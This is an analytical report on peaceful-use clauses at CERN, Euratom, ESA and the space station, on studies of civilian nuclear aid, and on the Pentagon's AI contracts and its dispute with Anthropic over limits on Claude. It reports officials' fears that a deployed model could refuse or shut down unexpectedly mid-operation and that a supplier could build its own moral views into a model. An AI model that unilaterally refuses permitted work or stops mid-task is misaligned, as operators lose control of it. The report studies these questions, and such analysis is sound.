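ESA has moved much further towards defence work in the past two years. In June 2025 its council cleared the way for the European Resilience from Space programme. The director general, Josef Aschbacher, said in an address published by ESA that October that the programme would provide intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, along with navigation and secure communications. Ministers meeting in Bremen in November gave the agency a "clear mandate" for "non-aggressive defence purposes", according to ESA (2025), which described this as a historic change. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) put the spending plan at €1.35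 billion and reported that ESA had never before funded an initiative to support its members' defence programmes.

The plan equals only about 6 per cent of the €22.3 billion that ministers approved for ESA as a whole, but members were keen to fund it. According to Parsonson, they pledged about €167 million for one Earth observation part of the programme, when ESA had asked for €100 million. But they offered just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, when ESA had hoped for €3.7 billion. Science did better, partly because members have to pay for it, and its budget will grow by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation. In January 2026 ESA appointed Laurent Jaffart to run a new directorate whose duties include supporting its members' defence priorities. ESA and Poland are also considering a Polish centre for security and dual-use work.

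For decades before this, members that wanted military satellites had run their own. Britain launched its first Skynet communications satellite in 1969, before ESA existed. France, with Italy and Spain as partners, put its first Helios spy satellite into orbit in 1995, and Germany began launching radar satellites for its armed forces in 2006. Helios went up on an Ariane 4, a rocket ESA had developed. The peaceful-use clause had kept spy satellites out of ESA's programmes and left them to national ones, but ESA's rocket still gave France a European way to launch one.

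Evidence from 2026 suggests that governments are not ready to share their military satellites, despite ESA's new mandate. Gleason (2026) observes that European countries have kept many space capabilities under national control. Euronews' *Seven EU countries push back against Brussels plans for military space* (2026) reported that Germany, France and five others objected in October to the European Commission's proposed Space Shield. They wanted it to concentrate on protecting the EU's own space systems and to leave military capabilities to national governments. A few days later, La Lettre's *France rallies European space commands* (2026) reported that the French defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, had set up a forum of defence staffs from 30 countries as a counterweight to the Commission.

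These disputes concern the EU, which is separate from ESA and has partly different members. But Aschbacher has made a similar point about his own agency. He told AFP, in an interview carried by SpaceWar, that "defence is always a matter of national sovereignty", though he thought countries could pool some assets, such as satellite images.

### The space station and the American veto

When President Reagan invited allies to join a space station in 1984, the Pentagon had already concluded that it did not need a crewed one. Negotiators could therefore avoid the subject of military use. Physics Today reported in 1987 that NASA reminded its foreign partners that the Pentagon was a potential user, although under its agreements with them the station would serve only peaceful purposes. In private, senior NASA officials assumed that those running the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme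 for defence against nuclear missiles, would want to use the station.

In December 1986 the Pentagon asked for assured access to the space station. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* cited a trade magazine's report that the next round of talks would wait until Washington had found a way to stop Europe, Japan or Canada from vetoing military use. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (1987), dated 3 February and now public, instructed negotiators to make the partners accept that the United States could use its own part of the station, and a Canadian robotic servicing system, for national security. The United States would not need the partners' consent and would not necessarily let them review the work. The directive also called for a station that the United States could run by itself if every partner withdrew.

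In April 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the secretary of state that America should build the space station alone if its partners insisted on barring military activities or on an equal say in running it. The partners planned to contribute almost $4 billion between them.

The Pentagon had few plans for using the space station it was demanding access to. The station's intended orbit would not have taken it over the Soviet Union, and a spy satellite in a polar orbit would have been far more useful. In March 1988 the Pentagon sent Congress a list of 13 possible experiments, eight of them almost identical to ones it already had approval to fly on the shuttle. It said it planned no weapons tests but did not rule out some missile defence research. A defence ministry may insist on sovereign control over something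 it hardly expects to use, because it cannot predict what it will want in thirty years.

Under the resulting rule, in Article 9 of the 1998 agreement, the partner that provides a part of the station "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". Europe can therefore refuse an American military experiment in the European laboratory, but cannot stop one in the American laboratory. A partner also cannot use the rule to withhold resources that come from the station's shared infrastructure. This exception probably covers the Canadian robotic system, so the United States seems to have got most of what it wanted on that point too.

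An AI project could adopt the same rule by letting each member judge the use of its own copy of a model, which would make the charter easier to sign. But the station's laboratories stay attached to it, so the other partners' crews can see them, whereas a member could run its copy of the model in a military data centre that no other member ever entered.

### What each clause controlled

| Organisation | Wording | Who decides | Members' military work outside |
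|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | "no concern with work for military requirements" | The council, then the International Court of Justice | British and French nuclear weapons |
| Euratom | Safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" | The state that processes the material | French and, from 1973, British nuclear weapons |
| European Space Agency | "exclusively peaceful purposes" | Members together, when they approve programmes | National spy and communications satellites |
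| Space station | The provider decides "whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes" | Each partner, for its own part | Spy satellites; American and Russian anti-satellite weapons |

The clauses had useful effects inside the organisations. CERN could admit West German physicists just six years after the American military government in Germany had refused some of them even a modest accelerator. France's partners in Euratom got inspectors into French civilian plants. ESA could concentrate on science and civilian satellites for its first decades. The European and Japanese partners in the International Space Station kept the right to bar military work from their own laboratories.

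Members remained free to develop weapons outside the organisations. Some chose not to, but generally because of other commitments. West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons when Euratom was founded, and Sweden's decision not to build them had little to do with CERN.

The limits on military use were strictest in the field with the least direct military value and had the widest exemption in the field with the most. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, especially since they exclude any projects that failed because governments could not agree on a clause. But the negotiations suggest that the pattern was more than chance. Rabi left out the reactor because he expected governments to fight over it, and when the six Euratom states tried to share reactors, France refused to give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

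The wording of the charters also mattered. ESA's members could stretch "peaceful" to cover surveillance for their armed forces, but such work would be hard to fit within CERN's clause, under which the organisation has no concern with "military requirements". Supporters of a civilian AI project could borrow CERN's wording to prevent the same drift, but they would be asking governments to accept the strictest of the four clauses for a technology that armies already want. None of these organisations persuaded its members to do that.

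Nearly all the states involved were also allies or neutrals. The exception, Russia, joined the station after the Americans and their allies had settled how to handle military use. Even among allies, France refused to give up a weapon it had not yet built, and the Pentagon insisted on keeping access to a station it barely needed. The United States and China trust each other far less, and they would be negotiating over systems that both already use.

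## Statistical studies of civilian nuclear aid and weapons programmes

Between 1950 and 2000, governments signed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. With so many cases, researchers can test whether countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek a bomb. They disagree, partly because they counted different kinds of help.

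In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled agreements on civilian nuclear aid and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He later wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the risk was greatest when a country went through an international crisis after receiving aid.

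The likely reason is that a country with trained engineers and a reactor can build a bomb more cheaply, so a smaller threat may be enough to justify doing so. In the worked example, reducing the cost of a military programme from 4 to 2 had the same effect.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapons designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that can make such material (Wilson Center, *Exporting the Bomb*). He found that these transfers were an important cause of the spread of nuclear weapons. France, for example, gave Israel such assistance from 1959 to 1965. Most observers believe that Israel had built its first weapon by 1967 (Kroenig 2010, *Exporting the Bomb*). Kroenig was also one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in an exchange published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation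 and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010).

Countries can get nuclear technology from the IAEA as well as from nuclear-armed states (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014). The agency grew out of Atoms for Peace and also inspects civilian plants to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if the agency had given them technical help with the fuel cycle, the series of steps that includes enriching uranium and processing used fuel.

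### Countries that want aid because they want a bomb

A government that wants nuclear weapons may seek civilian aid for that reason, and this selection bias can make aid look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want the bomb, and 16 of those 20 obtain civilian aid, compared with 24 of the other 80. Suppose also that a quarter of the countries that want the bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not they receive aid, and that none of the others do. Four of the 40 recipients would then start a programme (10 per cent), compared with one of the 60 non-recipients (under 2 per cent). Recipients would be six times as likely to start one, even though aid had no effect.

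Some countries wanted a bomb before they built civilian reactors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists five that began building power reactors only after they had started weapons programmes: France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden designed its civilian programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. Researchers try to account for this by measuring civilian activity a year before a weapons programme begins, but a government may have wanted a bomb for much longer than that before making a formal decision.

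Suppliers could also have created the opposite bias by refusing to help the countries they distrusted most. Miller found only one case, Libya, in which other governments prevented a suspected proliferator from building a power reactor, and Libya already had a weapons programme.

### Miller's study of nuclear energy

For every year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor running or under construction, and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The table gives his main results, though some comparisons cover slightly different years.

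| | No nuclear energy programme | Nuclear energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

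The percentages in the first row, which seem to support Fuhrmann, represent only about four new weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy and eleven in countries without it. Countries that build power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller took this into account, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine statistical models, nuclear energy appeared to reduce the odds slightly.

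There are so few cases that a moderate effect in either direction could go undetected. The second row depends heavily on North Korea, where an American-led consortium briefly worked on a power reactor before abandoning it. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 5 of 10 with an energy programme and 2 of 7 without one.

Miller's results and Fuhrmann's may both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, and Miller excluded research reactors. A country that receives a research reactor and some training gains useful skills and gives up very little. A country that builds power stations also gains skills, but it comes to depend on foreign fuel and draws attention from foreign intelligence agencies.

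### Scrutiny and dependence

The intelligence figures come from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries. These assessments may not be representative, because governments do not declassify papers at random, but they suggest that analysts were much less likely to miss a weapons programme in a country with power reactors. The analysts were hardly more accurate overall, though. They were correct about 37 per cent of the time for countries with energy programmes and 33 per cent for the others. Their mistakes were mostly overestimates for countries with energy programmes and mostly underestimates for the others.

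A government trying to stop a small country from building its first bomb may be able to tolerate an exaggerated warning. Exaggeration could be a serious mistake between rivals, because a government that overestimates the other side's programme has a reason to expand its own. A joint AI project might lead members to overestimate their rivals' military programmes if it showed them how much their rivals knew, but not what the rivals' defence ministries were doing with that knowledge.

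Dependence on foreign supplies could restrain a country more directly. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sweden meant its reactors to help produce a bomb, but they used American heavy water, which it had promised to use peacefully. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that a different type of reactor, using enriched American uranium, would be cheaper, though it would also bring American inspections. The US government kept the price of this fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. Sweden's civilian programme became an obstacle to its weapons programme, though it was meant to support it.

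Taiwan already had a weapons programme when it began building nuclear power stations in the 1970s. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. South Korea came under similar pressure from the United States and Canada. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. The fuel threat was probably not the only reason, since the United States also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid. Miller accepts that America's friends were easy cases for his argument.

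A civilian nuclear industry can also lobby against nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because it might harm their plans to reprocess used fuel.

In these cases, the threat of losing electricity works much like the threat of expulsion in the worked example. It also fails if nobody is willing to impose the penalty. The United States did not threaten sanctions against France, which chose reactors that could make both electricity and plutonium for its weapons. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign policy aims seemed more important.

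### CIRUS and India's 1974 test

The best-known case of civilian nuclear aid being used to make a bomb is CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada agreed to build and largely finance. The reactor used natural uranium fuel and needed heavy water to keep the reaction going. The US Atomic Energy Commission sold India ten tons of heavy water in February 1955, according to the Arms Control Association. India promised both suppliers that it would use what they provided for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked.

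As the reactor ran, it turned some of its uranium into plutonium, which Indian chemists could separate from the used fuel. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with this plutonium. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had therefore kept its promise. Canada disagreed and later ended its nuclear cooperation with India. As with the space agencies, much depended on the meaning of "peaceful", which nobody had settled in advance.

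There had been warnings that India might seek a bomb. In January 1955, a month before the heavy water sale, India's nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. American officials refused, but they never suspected that he wanted a bomb. They worried that India might move closer to the Soviet Union and China, and were eager to sell. That September, Isidor Rabi, who had kept a reactor out of CERN, told a State Department adviser that without effective controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had plutonium.

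The CIRUS reactor is better evidence that civilian aid can supply a weapons programme than that it makes a country want one. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964, so India had a strong motive even without the Canadian reactor.

### URENCO and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together through a joint venture, URENCO. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at great speed to separate out the lighter uranium-235. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if the gas passes through them more times, material for bombs. No country broke a promise in the case of URENCO. It is one of the closest nuclear parallels to a joint AI project because the three governments were sharing a civilian technology with an obvious military use.

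Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate German documents on advanced centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 knowing the designs and which companies made the parts, and then led the enrichment work that produced uranium for Pakistan's bombs. From 1987 to 2002, according to the Belfer Center's *Exporting the Bomb*, he helped Pakistan pass nuclear material and technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

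Miller dates the start of Pakistan's weapons programme to January 1972, so its government did not get the idea from URENCO. Khan gave Pakistan a faster and better way to make the material for weapons. URENCO did not need to lose any uranium for this to happen, so inspectors who checked its stocks would have found nothing wrong.

### How well safeguards worked

American officials knew early on that inspections would be imperfect. According to NuclearPolicy101's summary of congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 on the IAEA's proposed safeguards, no procedure could prevent every diversion of material to weapons, and the agency would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened. Even under strict inspection, up to 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production and about 2 per cent of used reactor fuel could go unaccounted for, which would be enough for many bombs. Inspections of plants that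 process nuclear material in bulk still have some of the same weaknesses, according to NuclearPolicy101.

Suppliers made matters worse by neglecting their own rules. The United States ordinarily required customers to return used fuel for processing, which would have prevented them from keeping the plutonium, but it did not enforce this strictly. Other suppliers were even less strict. The Arms Control Association names India, Pakistan, South Africa and Israel as countries that the controls failed to stop.

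Other countries avoided civilian power altogether. In 1983 CIA analysts, who were watching for the civilian route to a bomb, saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. They thought its chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq instead turned to enriching uranium in secret, and Miller estimates that it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the effort.

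Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never seriously tried to build a bomb. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. These restrictions, together with inspections and the threat of losing fuel, probably stopped some weapons programmes and slowed others. The Arms Control Association also counts Argentina as a success, though scholars still disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

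Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and both had secretly built enrichment plants. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check plants in the other. But by then both had replaced military governments with civilian ones, and relations had been improving for years. The inspections may have made mutual restraint last, but they are weaker evidence that inspections can produce restraint.

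### What applies to AI

The studies give a fairly good idea of how a joint AI project might affect members without advanced military AI. They would learn skills they could use elsewhere, as the recipients of civilian nuclear aid in Fuhrmann's study did, and the project could influence them only while they still needed it. A nuclear power station needs new fuel every year or two, but a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it without help. The project would keep more influence if it ran the best models on its own servers and sold access cheaply, as the United States did with enriched uranium. Defence ministries that insist on sovereign control would be reluctant to rely on those servers, and a member that lost access could turn to an open-weight model or a private company.

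Khan's route would be easier in AI, where an employee could take the finished model as well as the knowledge of how to build it. Detection would probably be harder too, since a data centre's purpose is much less obvious from outside than a power reactor's.

Countries that were able to build nuclear weapons also needed time to do so, which gave other governments a chance to apply pressure. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons. To get a weapon, they would still have had to produce the material, then design and build a bomb. By contrast, adapting a civilian AI model for some military uses, such as intelligence analysis, might take only weeks.

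The studies are much less informative about the United States and China. Fuhrmann and Miller asked whether countries started weapons programmes or acquired their first bomb, not whether nuclear-armed states built more. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested bombs before 1950, so the studies don't cover their arms race. The armed forces of the United States and China already use AI, and the race between them depends on how quickly they expand that use. A threat to withdraw access might restrain smaller members that could not train a frontier model themselves, but the United States or China could carry on alone.

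## Contracts and court rulings: what militaries have asked of AI developers since 2024

The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies. Since 2024, official announcements, a freedom-of-information lawsuit and a bitter court case have revealed much about the terms. Unlike the Cold War papers, these records concern AI itself, and they come from a government that a civilian joint project would strongly want as a member.

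### From bans to defence work

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using them to develop weapons. In November 2024, Meta, whose Llama licence ruled out most military applications, made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise to keep its AI out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* treats the OpenAI and Google changes as a retreat from the companies' earlier commitments.

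Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relaxed many of its restrictions for government customers but kept some. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed these agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that select and kill targets without a person's decision.

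These bans were company policies, which a company can change by editing a web page, whereas CERN would have to amend a treaty to change its ban. A civilian AI project would therefore have very weak protection against military work if it relied on its suppliers' own rules.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office's head, Doug Matty, said that AI was changing the Pentagon's ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries".

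More than 400 pages of contract papers came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for them with help from a non-profit group. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses, which range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", fit that description reasonably well, though the phrase might be standard procurement wording.

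Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief officials on the performance of their models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models, and send engineers and policy staff to war games. Google would also report on adversaries' AI techniques. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. It hoped this exchange would help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

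A civilian project would probably draw its engineers from the same few companies. Some engineers would arrive knowing what the Pentagon needed, and some would later go back to work on it. This kind of spillover could happen without anyone stealing a model or breaking a rule.

An amendment dated 27 February 2026 tied OpenAI's contract more closely to operations. It provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that another of the released papers contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the document was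 the signed version, but withdrew the statement hours later. At the least, someone in the Pentagon seems to have wanted a model that would rarely refuse a request.

The four contracts are small by military standards. If they reached their ceilings over two years, they would cost $400 million a year, about 0.04 per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly a trillion dollars. But their price is a poor measure of the models' military value, because the companies had already paid to develop the models for commercial customers.

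The papers are much better evidence of what the Pentagon asked for than of what it got. Officials blacked out the descriptions of work they had added since July 2025, and OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks that had been released by September. The published passages don't show whether any prototype helped in combat or only sped up paperwork.

### "Any lawful use"

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the company and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new portal for military staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

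Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. He thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. He said he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

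Pentagon officials thought that a company had no business setting such limits, because the elected president and the officials he appoints, not a company's executives, answer for how the country fights. They also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

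Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. It could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. It also could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so the Pentagon could have signed the agreement and broken it with little risk that Anthropic would notice. The Pentagon still refused to sign, which suggests that defence ministries may take the wording of a peaceful-use clause seriously even when nobody can enforce it.

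Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he also said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

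Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that by September no other American company had received this designation.

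On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. (The case names refer to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| | California case | Washington case |
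|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin suspends the measures | 8 April 2026: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: Lin finds the measures unlawful | 25 September 2026: the court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

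Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had the access to do this. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might build its own moral views into a model before delivering it.

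Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had used Claude for two years with the restrictions in place, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had kept negotiating after declaring the company a danger. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the designation did not meet the terms of Section 3252. But both she and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier.

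The appeals court in Washington took a far more deferential view of the other law. In April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

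Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views.

The ruling depended heavily on a few verbs in the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar bad actors in mind. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic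 does it", according to the opinion as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor would count as a risk if it was willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thought unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different meaning.

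On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling stops it from barring its contractors from all other business with Anthropic.

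Henderson's warning would easily apply to a civilian joint project. A project that banned all military use and was prepared to enforce the ban would restrict the Pentagon far more than Anthropic tried to. If the majority's reading survives, a defence secretary could probably exclude the project's models from military systems, including models that contractors had built into their own products.

### The move to other suppliers

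OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract on the day of Trump's order, and Google and xAI soon reached agreements for classified networks too. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The targeting programme Maven had switched from Anthropic's products months earlier.

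Michael also said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before the dispute. If so, the American military moved about nine-tenths of its classified work off its only frontier model in a little over six months. Taiwan could not have replaced its American reactor fuel nearly as easily. A member would fear expulsion from a joint AI project much less if three companies were ready to sell it something comparable.

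The military had difficulty replacing Claude. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, American commanders kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had banned it. Amodei later told Bloomberg that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. His answer fits the court record, which shows that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

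GenAI.mil, a portal that has never included Claude, is for more ordinary work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, and officials and OpenAI have said its uses include planning, logistics and filling in travel forms.

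One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Users of the portal could not build agents or connect a model to an email inbox. This is only one person's impression, but it agrees with Steckler's finding that the American military is slow to absorb AI, so the figure of three million potential users doesn't measure military strength.

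### Could a military rely on a civilian project?

Among AI suppliers that set any limits on use, Anthropic was about as accommodating as a military could expect. It was American, it had security clearance, and it allowed its models to be used for espionage and cyberattacks. A joint project that adopted CERN's wording would refuse all military work and answer to a council of mostly foreign governments, and the US government could not threaten it with the Defense Production Act. Officials who regarded two restrictions from Anthropic as a veto over the armed forces are very unlikely to let those forces depend on such a project.

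Governments with such contracts might still be willing to join a civilian project. The United States could send scientists to a civilian laboratory, benefit from the medicines and economic growth it produced, and keep buying military models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A strict clause against military use might suit the Pentagon, because it would not have to negotiate conditions on the project's models. The contracts therefore suggest that a civilian project would shift military work to other suppliers more than it would lead governments to refuse to take part. Unlike with nuclear energy in the 1950s, governments would not need to build a separate military programme, because the suppliers are already under contract.

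This would change if the project pulled well ahead of the companies. Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, offers a small example of how governments behave when a supplier they distrust has something they want. In April 2026, while the Pentagon still officially considered the company a risk, Anthropic executives met senior White House officials to discuss collaborating on the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying it. If a civilian project had the best model in the world, defence ministries would probably look for ways around its clause before giving up on using the model.

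### Politics and ordinary purchasing

Domestic politics also played a large part in the dispute, which may make the military's objection to limits look stronger than it was. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to staff that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not supported the president. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, calls the affair a "dominance play", and Lin's findings largely support him. Another administration might have accepted the two limits, as this one did until autumn 2025. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a compromise was still achievable even then.

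OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed contract with the Pentagon forbids the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. If that is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to those it had refused from Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". The difference may lie in who decides whether a use is allowed, but outsiders cannot check this because the Pentagon blacked out the contract's whole section on oversight.

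The move to several suppliers also doesn't prove much about sovereign control. Militaries like to have more than one source for anything important, since a single supplier can fall behind or raise its prices. Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. The Pentagon had also signed contracts with four companies in July 2025, before the talks over GenAI.mil began.

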